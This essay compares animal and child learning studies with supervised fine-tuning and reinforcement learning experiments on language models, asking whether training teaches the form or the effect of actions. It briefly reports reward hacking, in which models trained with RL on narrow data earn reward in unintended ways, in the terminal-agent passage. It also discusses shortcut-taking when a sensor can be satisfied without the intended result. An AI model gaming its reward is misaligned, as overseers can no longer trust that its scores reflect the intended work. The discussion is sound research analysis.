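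Skinner wrote that operant behavior prepares an organism only for a future "similar to the selecting past". The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 1* (2020) reproduces the passage.

### Four test situations

Suppose a teenager has to lock the back door at night. Her father showed her how. He lifts the handle twice, a habit from an older door that used to stick, and then turns a knob that pushes out the bolt. A sensor reports to her parents' phone whether the bolt is out, and if it is, she gets some money the next morning. She may be copying her father's movements (a form class). The money may have strengthened whatever she did on the nights when the bolt went out (selection by effect only). Or she may act to get the door locked and change her actions when they stop working (present control).

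One night the knob has come off, but a label on a keypad says that pressing 1 also moves the bolt. If she has a form class, she twists where the knob was. If her behavior is only selected by effect, she uses the keypad if it has earned her money before. If it hasn't, she twists where the knob was and then tries other things she has done with doors. If her behavior is under present control, she reads the label and presses 1.

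A copier keeps the double lift of the handle, even though it is useless. Under selection by effect, if she is paid for a locked door and the door locks equally often with or without the double lift, the lift should stay about as common as it was before the payments began, unless it is some trouble to her. It might even become more common by accident, because it keeps occurring just before a reward. However, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review of studies in which rewards arrive regardless of behavior, found little support for accidental reinforcement. Under present control, she drops the lift once she can see that the bolt moves without it, provided that skipping it saves her some trouble.

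On another night, a note asks the teenager to leave the door unlocked because her brother is coming home without a key. The copier locks it anyway. A teenager whose behavior is only selected by effect also locks it, and keeps doing so until the lack of payment weakens the habit. A teenager under present control leaves it unlocked the first time. Psychologists use the same logic in outcome devaluation, where they make a reward worthless and then test whether an animal still works for it. This situation can reveal present control, but it can't distinguish a form class from selection by effect.

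Finally, the sensor registers only the bolt, which can come out while the door is still ajar. If the girl copies her father, she closes the door first, as he does. If her behavior is only selected by effect, she leaves the door ajar once she has done so by chance and been paid. Under present control, she may leave it ajar as soon as she understands the sensor if the result controlling her behavior is the money, but she won't if that result is a secure house.

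Artiga discusses a similar gap between what a learning process rewards and what it is for. A mouse gets sick from blackberries contaminated by acid rain and afterwards avoids blackberries, even though they are nutritious. Her conditioning has worked just as it does when a mouse learns to avoid a poisonous plant. Price concludes that her avoidance is a mistake only relative to the function of the learning mechanism, which evolved to protect animals from poison. Similarly, the teenager who bolts an open door is doing what the payments selected, and she is mistaken relative to her parents' purpose in paying her.

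| Situation | Form class | Selected by effect only | Under present control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained action is unavailable, but another gives the same result | Repeats the trained action or a close copy | Uses the other action if reward has strengthened it or something it shares; otherwise needs new rewards | Uses the other action at once, if the learner knows what it does |
| The demonstrations contained useless steps | Keeps the steps | Keeps them about as often as before reward training, unless they reduce the reward | Drops them when the learner can tell they are useless and omitting them saves something |
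| The result is redefined or no longer wanted, and the learner can tell | Continues as before | Continues until new consequences change the behavior | Stops or changes course at once |
| The recorded result can be had in an unintended way | Keeps to the demonstrated way | Uses the shortcut if reward has strengthened it or something it shares | Uses the shortcut once the learner recognizes it, if the recorded result is in control; otherwise avoids it |

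### Observations that would count against each column

If the trained model immediately switches to an action that works but looks nothing like the demonstrations, that would be evidence against a form class, as long as training made the switch more likely than it was in the base model.

Selection by effect alone would be hard to defend if the learner changed course before any new reward, either by adopting an action with no link to earlier rewards or by abandoning an action whose result was no longer wanted. A follower of Skinner could answer that the teenager obeys the note because people have rewarded her for obeying notes. This is quite plausible, and it is hard to rule out for language models, whose training usually includes many instructions. But if past rewards have made behavior depend on information about its result, that information now controls the behavior. The answer explains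 how this control arose but doesn't show that it is absent.

If the learner kept performing the old action after clear notice that its result had changed, that would be evidence against present control, the claim that the intended result currently guides the action. The experimenter would have to check separately that the learner understood the notice and could perform the alternative. Ignoring a shortcut is weaker evidence against present control, because the learner may still be pursuing the intended result by the longer route.

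### What a frozen policy can respond to

A rat keeps learning while an experimenter tests it, but developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before testing. The model's probabilities, π(y | x), can then change only if the input x does. If the input doesn't show that the knob has come off, the model will keep trying to turn it, whether the actions it learned in training shared a form or an effect.

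The sign can come from a sentence in the prompt, an error message or a new screenshot. A model that must answer at once has only the prompt, but in a task with several steps, the result of a failed action can become part of the next input, so the model can change course even though its parameters stay fixed.

Because models usually sample their responses at random, a single switch may be luck. A better measure is how much the notice changes the probability of the alternative action:

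sensitivity = π(alternative | x with the notice) − π(alternative | x without it)

Suppose the base model uses the alternative 10 percent of the time without the notice and 60 percent with it, and the trained model uses it 5 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. Training has reduced sensitivity to the notice from 50 percentage points to 15. Testing only the trained model would show that it still responds to the notice, but not that training weakened the response.

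## Experiments on animals and children

Unlike a frozen model, a rat can learn during a test, so psychologists change the situation and record what the animal does before it can learn from any new reward. Some rats stop working for a food once they no longer want it, while others carry on. Chimpanzees and children who watch the same demonstration also differ in how much of its form they copy. Whether a learner was trained by imitation or by reward therefore doesn't fully determine whether it reproduces the form of an action or pursues its effect.

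### Movements and places in mazes

An early account of maze learning was entirely about form. Carr and Watson (1908) deprived rats of their other senses, one or several at a time, and concluded that a rat runs a familiar maze mainly by the feel of its own movements. *The Analysis of Maze Learning* (1935), a textbook chapter, describes similar work in which an experimenter changed the sawdust on the floor, moved the light, and tested blind rats and rats without whiskers. These changes had little effect. When Carr and Watson shortened some alleys of a maze that their rats knew well, the rats ran headlong into the end walls. Food had rewarded their earlier runs, but they carried over the old running distance to the altered maze.

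On this view, a maze habit is a chain in which the feel of each movement sets off the next. Karl Lashley and Josephine Ball tested this by cutting spinal cord pathways that carry such signals, and their rats could still run the maze. Hunter (1929) was not persuaded, because the maze was a simple alternation of right and left turns, the cuts might have spared some of the signals, and cues from the maze and its surroundings could have compensated for the lost ones.

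Macfarlane (1930), in *The Rôle of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning*, changed the movement and left the nerves intact. He trained some rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then put a floor under the water so that they had to wade. Other rats learned by wading and then had to swim. The change disturbed them briefly, but they kept to the correct route. Swimming and wading use the muscles differently, so the rats can't have learned only a chain of particular movements. The experiment is weaker evidence that food alone linked swimming and wading, because the two also shared a sequence of turns and the same sights. Palmer's shared elements could therefore explain the carryover too.

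Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of their surroundings. In *Studies in Spatial Learning II*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared how quickly rats learn a place and how quickly they learn a turn. They started rats from either end of a cross-shaped maze. For one group, the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For another group, the food was always to the right. All eight rats that had to learn a place did so within eight trials. Of the eight that had to learn a turn, five hadn't mastered it after 72 trials.

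Researchers at other laboratories found that turns were easier to learn. Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of Cues in Mazes*, reviewed the dispute and argued that rats use whatever cues they have. They learn a place more easily when many landmarks are visible, and a turn more easily when the surroundings are plain.

A rat that always returns to the same place may have learned only to head in a certain direction. Whyte's *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* distinguishes these two kinds of learning. If the food is at the east end of the maze, a rat that finds it from either start runs east every time, whether it has learned the place or the direction. To tell which, an experimenter can move the whole maze east until its west end stands where the food used to be. A rat that has learned the place will then run west, while one that has learned the direction will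 still run east.

One animal can also learn both a place and a turn. Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to reach food from a fixed starting arm and tested them from the opposite side on days 8 and 16. Most of the rats went to the old place on day 8 and made the old turn on day 16. But when the experimenters temporarily silenced the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, for the day 16 test, the rats went to the old place again. They had kept the earlier learning even though further training had changed what they did. The reward was the same throughout, so we couldn't predict which of the two an animal would do in a test just from knowing that it learned from reward.

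### The cats that rubbed the pole

Guthrie and Horton (1946), in *Cats in a Puzzle Box*, seemed to have good evidence that animals repeat a form even when any form would work. They put cats in a glass-fronted box with a pole in it and salmon outside. Pushing the pole in any direction opened the door, and a camera photographed each cat at the moment of release. Over about 800 escapes, the cats were very repetitive. One would back into the pole again and again, and another would rub it with the same flank in nearly the same pose.

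Any push worked the release mechanism, much as any press works Skinner's lever, yet individual cats kept to their own forms of movement. Edwin Guthrie took this as support for his theory that an animal in a familiar situation repeats the last thing it did there. On this theory, the cat repeats the successful movement because it left the box before it could do anything else there, so the salmon doesn't need to strengthen the movement.

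Moore and Stuttard (1979) offered a simpler explanation in *Dr. Guthrie and Felis domesticus*. Cats greet people by rubbing their heads and flanks against nearby objects, and Guthrie and Horton had watched the cats from in front of the glass. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box where moving the rod had no effect. The cats still rubbed against it when they could see a person, but not when nobody was there.

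Their result leaves little reason to think the repeated poses came from training, since cats make the same movements without it. The original cats may still have learned something from escaping. Guthrie and Horton didn't compare the poses with untrained behavior, a comparison that the hypothesis about language models also requires.

### Making the reward worthless

None of these experiments changed how much the animals wanted the food. Outcome devaluation does, and it is the most direct test of whether behavior that reward has strengthened still depends on the value of its result. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used the following procedure:

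1. Rats press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get a second kind, which arrives whether they press or not.
2. The experimenters remove the lever. Some rats eat the kind of pellet they used to earn and then get an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Other rats become ill after eating the free kind. After a few such pairings, the rats avoid whichever pellets came before the illness.
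3. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer delivers food. The experimenters count the presses.
4. The experimenters bring back the pellets to check that the rats still have the aversion.

The rats that had become ill after eating the earned pellets pressed the lever less than those that had become ill after eating the free ones. Both groups had earned the same food by pressing the same lever, and both had been ill, so neither past rewards nor illness in general explains the difference. The rats must have learned which type of pellet they got by pressing the lever, and they used that knowledge when the pellet became repellent.

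The test in step 3 has to take place without food. If a press still delivered the spoiled pellet, the rat could learn during the test to stop pressing, and a drop in pressing would no longer show what it had known beforehand. Rats can still learn during the test that pressing no longer produces food, but this applies equally to both groups, so the measure is the difference between them. This measure is closely related to the sensitivity measure for a frozen policy.

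Adams (1982) found a limit to this dependence in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was paired with illness. Rats that had made 500 learned to avoid the pellets but kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been paired with illness. The extra 400 rewards had made pressing less dependent on whether the rats still wanted the food, and psychologists call such persistent behavior a habit.

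Whether devaluation reduces pressing depends on the rule for delivering food as well as the number of rewards. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared two such rules. Under a ratio rule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. Under an interval rule, food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so pressing faster brings little extra. With similar amounts of reward, devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained on the ratio rule but not in those trained on the interval rule. A plausible reason is that an animal on the interval rule has less experience of its pressing affecting how much food it gets.

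Long training doesn't always produce habits either. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on more than one response, each earning a different food, and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people by overtraining. Insensitivity to devaluation is also harder to establish than sensitivity, because the evidence for it is the absence of a difference between two groups, and a small difference is easy to miss.

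Adams's result still refutes a strong version of the RL half of the hypothesis, which holds that learning from reward guarantees that behavior will adjust when its result changes. We can't infer from it how common habits are in rats, much less in language models, whose training differs from a rat's in almost every detail.

A rat that ignores devaluation also need not be repeating a fixed movement. It might press the lever with either paw or its nose, and still press for food that it won't eat. Adams counted lever presses regardless of the movement that produced them, so his experiment provides evidence about what controls the pressing at present, but little evidence about its form.

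### Copying what someone did and copying what it achieved

Research on imitation addresses form more directly, because the experimenter chooses which form the learner sees. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) defines imitation as copying the form of another individual's actions. In emulation, the observer reproduces the desirable results by other means. Overimitation is copying steps that are visibly unnecessary for the result.

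These definitions leave out what the observer understands. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, note that some researchers reserve "imitation" for copying guided by an understanding of the demonstrator's goal and call copying without that understanding "mimicry". By that standard, some of what the literature calls overimitation may be mimicry.

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested whether learners copy less of the form when they can see what each step does. The experiment used two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A reward lay at the bottom of a sloping tube behind a small door in the front. A human demonstrator first removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, where the stick only hit a barrier. The demonstrator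 then opened the front door, put the stick in and pulled out the reward. An observer could see through the clear walls that the barrier kept the stick away from the tube.

Twelve wild-born chimpanzees, aged 2 to 6, took part first at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of the next two attempts. Half began with the opaque box and half with the clear one, then they switched. Sixteen children aged 3 and 4, from nurseries in Scotland, later did almost the same task with a sticker as the reward. The table gives the median percentage of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

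| Learners | First box | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees | Clear | 8 | 0 |
| Children | Opaque | 71 | 80 |
| Children | Clear | 80 | 75 |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied much of the useless part and then largely stopped when they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box mostly left it out from their first attempt, before they could have learned from their own success. The children copied the useless part with both boxes.

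Horner and Whiten also checked that the chimpanzees could have understood why the top hole was useless. Given two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled, they chose correctly in a median of 80 percent of trials. When a transparent barrier blocked one of two rewards, they chose the accessible one in 75 percent.

The chimpanzees that moved from the clear box to the opaque one kept ignoring the top hole, and Horner and Whiten suggest that they carried over their knowledge of how the box worked. But they had also just been rewarded on several attempts without using the hole. Selection by effect could therefore produce the same behavior, so only the first attempts with the clear box provide good evidence of present control.

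The chimpanzees did copy form to some extent. The demonstrator opened the front door by lifting it for half the animals and by sliding it for the other half. Chimpanzees that had seen the door lifted lifted it themselves in a median of 96 percent of openings, compared with 33 percent for those that had seen it slide. Among the children, the figures were 100 percent and 0 percent. A chimpanzee could therefore leave out a step that did nothing and still tend to carry out a useful step the way it had seen it done.

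This fits poorly with a simple division into form classes and effect classes. It also limits the comparison with SFT, which would have penalized a chimpanzee for skipping the top hole. Nobody penalized the chimpanzees for that, and they got the food either way. They used the demonstration as information about how to get a reward, which is closer to RL with a worked example in the prompt.

### Why children keep the useless steps

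Horner and Whiten suspected that the children were trying to please the adult, because children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, the experimenter therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. They still copied, and most put the bolt and door back before calling her in, so they weren't leaving evidence of the copying for her to find.

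Later experiments have confirmed that children overimitate, sometimes to extremes. Froese and Leavens mention a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after an adult had twisted it 16 times. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021), which reviews the field, reports the behavior in adults and in several cultures, but not in other primates. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop the steps they recognize as irrelevant.

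One explanation is that children misunderstand the object. If an adult does something deliberately, a child may conclude that it must help, or copy it for now and work out its purpose later. Copying would then be a reasonable policy for a learner surrounded by tools it doesn't yet understand. Other explanations are social. Children may copy to be like the adult, or because they think the demonstration shows the proper way to do things.

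Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, made misunderstanding unlikely. They tested 94 children, aged 5 to 8, with familiar objects that had no hidden mechanism. To get a toy duck out of a box, for instance, the demonstrator undid the fastenings, tapped the lid twice with a finger and took the lid off. The experimenter asked each child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly.

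Many of the children copied actions that they rated as silly, and overimitation increased with age. The older children copied more after watching a live demonstrator than after watching a video. Causal reasoning presumably improves between ages 5 and 8, so these findings fit a social motive better than the idea that children copy simply because they reason poorly about causes. A learner that keeps useless steps may therefore still be able to tell that they are useless.

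Schleihauf and Hoehl studied what children do when they learn of a shorter way to do a task. The 89 children, most of them 5 years old, first saw one adult tear up a third person's picture and another adult give the victim a new one. One of the two adults then got a marble out of a transparent box by a method with four useless steps, which included clapping and pushing a lever that did nothing. The children copied the unkind adult as much as the kind one. The other adult then showed them that the last step alone was enough.

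Overimitation dropped in both groups. Only the children who had seen the kind adult use the long method still overimitated more than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children at first copy without much thought, and that their feelings about the adult influence them once they see that they have a choice.

If the children's copying had been defined strictly by form, the second demonstration would not have changed it. Their behavior did change when they learned of an alternative, and how much it changed depended on whose method they would be abandoning. If being like a kind adult matters to a child, the useless steps do have an effect, though not on the box.

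### Separating the movement from its result

A learner may match a demonstration without copying its form. In *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, Zentall lists other reasons an observer may behave like a demonstrator. The observer may be predisposed to behave that way, like the cats with the pole. The presence of another animal may make it more active. The demonstrator may merely have drawn its attention to a place or an object, or the observer may have learned something about how the environment works.

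Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so Horner and Whiten's animals may have learned from the demonstrator only where to poke. In that case, the results with the opaque box show that they copied locations rather than a technique.

The choice between lifting and sliding the door was meant to meet this kind of objection, but the two actions also move the door in different directions, upward and sideways. A chimpanzee that watched only the door and then made it move the same way would match the demonstrator without copying any hand movement. To distinguish copying a movement from copying its effect, an experimenter needs different movements that have exactly the same effect on the object, or needs to show the movement and the effect separately.

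In a "ghost" display, an object moves with no visible demonstrator, so the observer sees only the effect. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* reports that chimpanzees failed to reproduce what they had seen in such displays, which counts against the idea that they learn only from results. However, they may have failed because they pay less attention when nobody is there. The paper also questions the old contrast between children who imitate and chimpanzees who emulate, because chimpanzees can pass on local ways of doing things by copying each other.

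*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) supports the older contrast. In its experiments, chimpanzees mainly reproduced the changes the demonstrator had made to the object, while children often reproduced the demonstrator's actions. The disagreement is hard to resolve because both species can copy results and actions, and the balance between the two varies with the task.

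Whether infants copy a movement or only its effect can depend on the demonstrator's situation. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later used their foreheads too. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21 percent did, and the others used their hands. Apparently the infants thought the forehead movement mattered only when she could have used her hands instead.

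Infants can also infer what someone meant to do from a failed demonstration. Meltzoff and Williamson describe experiments in which an adult tries to do something and fails, and the infant then does what the adult intended. The infant can't be copying the result, which it has never seen, and it doesn't copy the failed movement either. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to make this kind of inference.

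Species alone may not explain the difference in Horner and Whiten's table. The demonstrator was a human adult, so only the children were watching a member of their own species. The two groups had also grown up in very different conditions. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, argue more generally that comparisons between apes and children rely too heavily on Western samples, and they point to wide variation among both apes and children.

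The safest general conclusion is that a demonstration can't by itself determine which class of behavior a learner will acquire, since the same sequence of actions led some learners to copy nearly everything and others to leave out the useless part. The learner's earlier experience, motives and ability to see why a step works also matter. A pretrained language model brings a great deal to a demonstration too, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it resembles the children or the chimpanzees.

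### When likeness is the rewarded effect

In the experiments so far, likeness to a demonstrator has been a matter of form, but it can also be the effect that earns a reward. In *The development of imitation by reinforcing behavioral similarity to a model*, Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967) worked with three children with severe intellectual disabilities who imitated neither speech nor movement. An experimenter performed an act, such as raising an arm, and gave the child food only for an identical one. At first, the training was intensive, and the experimenter had to guide the child's limbs through the movement.

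As the children mastered more acts, they became much more likely to copy a new one at the first demonstration, before anyone had trained or rewarded it. The experimenters then added some acts that they never rewarded with food. The children kept copying these as long as copying other acts still earned food. When the experimenters instead gave food for going some time without imitating, the children copied less of everything, including the acts that had never earned food. Psychologists call this pattern generalized imitation.

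The copied acts had little in common as movements, but each resembled what the adult had just done, and the food had depended on that resemblance. The acts also weakened together when the rule for giving food changed, which is the test that Skinner and Palmer set for a real class. Generalized imitation therefore looks like an effect class in which the effect is likeness, even though each act is a faithful copy of a form.

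Palmer could reply that the acts share elements missing from a list of movements, such as watching the adult closely and comparing one's own posture with hers. That may well be true, and it would help explain how the class extends to new acts.

Baer and colleagues proposed that similarity between the child's act and the adult's had become rewarding in itself because it had so often come just before food. In *The Social Control of Generalized Imitation* (Steinman, 1970), children who copied both rewarded and unrewarded acts when they saw them one at a time mostly chose the rewarded act when they could choose between two. They could evidently tell the difference, so they may have copied the unrewarded acts because an adult seemed to expect it, rather than because similarity itself was rewarding.

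On either explanation, a child who copies a useless step may be doing it for its result. Counting useless steps can't distinguish this child from one who has only learned a sequence of movements. An experimenter would have to change the reward for matching the demonstrator, as Baer and colleagues did, and see whether the child's copying changes in response.

The same ambiguity arises when a developer rewards a language model for resembling a demonstration, but the model is tested differently. The children watched an adult on every trial and could match whatever she did. A fine-tuned model usually gets a new prompt with no demonstration, so it produces what its training made likely. Generalized imitation is more like the behavior of a model that has learned to follow examples in its prompt, since a new example can elicit a new form without changing the model's parameters.

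## Experiments that change the required action or the rule

A developer can change a trained language model's task by editing the prompt. One edit renames the actions, so that the word the model learned no longer works and a different word has the same effect. Another changes which answers are correct, so that an answer that succeeded in training now fails. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tried both in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. RL improved the model's performance under each change, and further SFT made it much worse. These results support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because in one of the two tasks the reward was for matching an expert's steps, and later experiments traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never varied.

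### New words for the same turns

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images. They started with SFT because RL on the base model failed. When asked for a card equation, for instance, the base model began writing a Python program to search for one, and the grader could find no answer to score. After SFT, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters) and continued training from it, with RL in some runs and more SFT in others, using equal amounts of computation.

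In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, such as turning right to face north and then going on until a certain hotel is on its right. At each point it can move forward, stop or turn. During training, it had to name its turns by compass direction, such as "north" or "northwest". In the test, the prompt required "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" instead. The correct route stayed the same, so the test changed the form of the action but not its effect.

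The table gives these results and those for the other changes that Chu and colleagues made, all in percent. The figures for the new turn words are shares of single steps that were correct, and those for the cards are shares of hands solved. The figures for new cities match 3, 14 and 2 of the 18 routes in that test, so SFT's decline there is one route.

| Task | Change | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
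|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, text | New turn words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | New turn words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, text | New card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | New card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Cards, images | New card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In the text version of the navigation task, the starting checkpoint already chose the right step 80.8 percent of the time with the new words. It could switch from "east" to "left" when the prompt called for it, so RL didn't have to teach this. RL raised accuracy by 11 points, while SFT nearly eliminated the ability to switch. Most of the gap between the two trained models therefore comes from the damage SFT did.

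That damage may be smaller than the 1.3 percent suggests. Moving forward has the same name under both rules, so a model that had lost only the new words for turns should still get the forward steps right. But the sample routes in Chu and colleagues' paper begin with a turn, and a route ends after two failed attempts at a step. A model that answers "northwest" at the first corner may therefore never reach the forward steps.

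According to the appendix of Chu and colleagues' paper, the model in this task received 1 point for each correct action at its current position and lost 1 point for a wrong action or 1.5 for failing to detect a landmark. It received nothing extra for reaching its destination, although the paper describes the reward as outcome-based. In the paper's evaluation, a step is correct if it matches the expert's action at that position, and the reward appears to use the same standard.

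RL and SFT therefore trained the model to produce the same words. Only one turn at a street corner follows the directions, so rewarding the right word gives the same scores as rewarding the right turn, as in the capital of France example. The test can show whether the trained response depends on a particular word, but not whether the model would find another way to the destination if a street were closed, because a detour would have lowered its score in training.

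This also means that the difference between form and effect in the reward can't explain why the two methods produced such different results. If anything, the hypothesis predicts a form class for both. Other differences between the methods might explain it. SFT raises the probability of every token in the expert's response, whereas this reward depended only on the action and the landmarks. RL also learns from the model's own responses, which may keep the model closer to where it started.

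The improvement with "left" and "right" after RL on compass words is less puzzling. Before naming an action, the model writes out what it observes and which line of the directions to carry out now. In the printed examples, that line contains both kinds of word, as in "turn right to face north". A model that has become better at finding the current line can copy either word from it. Palmer's account fits this well, because the two actions share most of the steps leading up to them.

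### New values for the same cards

The card game, GeneralPoints, comes closer to testing the RL half of the hypothesis. The model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 10 and two 2s, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 is a solution under the old rule. Under the new rule, the same cards add up to 27, and the model needs something like 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2. The rule change alters the result of the old equation, so a model that repeats it fails.

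Here the reward depended on the outcome. Any legal equation that made 24 earned 5 points, whatever its form, and other responses lost between 1 and 3. Yet in the text version, RL raised the score only from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while SFT reduced it to 3.4 percent.

The low scores have several possible causes. Every test hand contained a face card, so the model had to calculate with numbers above 10, which hadn't appeared in training. The test therefore combined a new rule with harder arithmetic. The prompts may also have contained an error. In the examples that Chu and colleagues print for the new rule, the task description gives the face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the answer format still gives the old value of 10. If the actual test prompts had the same error, both trained models received the same contradictory instructions. The comparison between them would still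 be valid, but it would be hard to say what a correct response shows.

The model also had up to five attempts at each hand and needed only one success. After a wrong equation, the prompt included a message that the equation was incorrect. Such feedback can let a policy with fixed weights change its answer. RL training included these failures and messages, and its gain on the new rule rose from 0.48 points when training allowed one attempt to 5.99 when it allowed ten. The main SFT runs used only correct first-attempt answers.

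To test whether this difference was responsible, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on sequences that contained errors and correction messages. Performance on the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the sequences varied the model's mistakes, but every face card in them still counted as 10, which is the rule the test changed.

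In the image version, RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, but the reward also deducted 1.5 points for misreading them, so the improvement didn't come only from rewarding correct equations. SFT did poorly on this version even under the trained rule, and none of ten further runs exceeded 30 percent. Its decline on new values and colors is therefore not clear evidence of a failure to generalize.

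### Reward training from an over-trained checkpoint

In another experiment by Chu and colleagues, RL did not restore flexibility that a model had already lost. They started RL from a checkpoint trained with SFT for so long that it got fewer than 1 percent of steps right with the new turn words. In one example, the model answers "northwest" when the current line is "Turn right to face northwest", although the prompt allows only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

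This is unsurprising, because the compass words remained correct throughout this training. A model would have earned the same reward whether it read the list of permitted words or ignored it, so the reward did not train a model to start using the list. In the successful runs, the starting checkpoint already used the list, and RL preserved that behavior.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a similar dependence in models that work through a computer's command line. Models trained on narrow demonstrations scored about the same after SFT as models trained on diverse ones, but the two groups differed substantially after RL. RL raised the narrowly trained models' scores on the familiar kind of task but lowered them on other benchmarks, which is consistent with reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in an unintended way. The same RL improved the diversely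 trained models' scores on the other benchmarks too. Models trained with RL but no SFT did worst.

### Old moves under new names

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the fixed prompt was the real problem. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. For Sokoban, they trained their two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,981 single moves chosen by a search program, all on a 6-by-6 grid with one box. The moves were always "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right".

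The test prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. After SFT, both models solved more than 90 percent of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. Success with the new names typically rose briefly early in training before it collapsed, so the length of SFT matters as well as the method.

A score of zero could mean that the models could no longer solve the puzzle under a new description, or that they solved it but answered in the wrong words. Lin and colleagues separated these possibilities in two ways. First, they measured validity, which in Sokoban is the share of responses that use a permitted name for a move, whether or not the move is good. Validity was high at the start of SFT and fell rapidly.

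They also built "fake" environments, in which the prompt described the moves as numbers but the program running the puzzle accepted only the old words. A model that followed the prompt would fail. Qwen solved 93 percent of these puzzles and Llama 90 percent, nearly as many as with an accurate prompt. In the fake version of the card game, the prompt gave new values but the program scored with the old ones. Llama solved 68 percent, compared with 71 percent under the trained rule.

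This is very close to what a form class predicts when the trained action stops working. The announcement barely changed what the models did. But they hadn't simply memorized strings, since they still chose moves that suited the positions of the boxes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the positions changed from one example to the next, so a model had to use them to predict the expert's move. The list of names never changed, so a model could predict every move without it.

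Qwen in the card game is an exception. After SFT it solved 1 percent of the fake hands and about a quarter of the hands in which face cards counted as 5 or 7. It had neither kept to the old values nor learned to use new ones reliably.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

If a fixed prompt causes the failure, a varied one should prevent it. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves in each Sokoban example with random words and explained in the prompt which move each word meant. They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The hardest puzzles have two boxes on a 10-by-10 grid.

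| Model and training | Old names | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Two boxes | Hardest | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain SFT | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen, both | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
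| Llama, plain SFT | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 8 | 90 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama, chain of thought | 99 | 32 | 43 | 21 | 58 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama, both | 99 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 43 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

With varied prompts, both models used action names they had never seen in training. Their success in the fake environment fell to zero because they now followed the announcement. The loss function was the same as in plain SFT, so Chu and colleagues were wrong to attribute the failure to SFT itself, at least for renamed actions.

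Varied prompts did little to improve success on harder puzzles. Demonstrations with a chain of thought helped more, raising success on two-box puzzles from 35 to 57 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 58 percent for Llama. Combining the two gave the best results in nearly every column.

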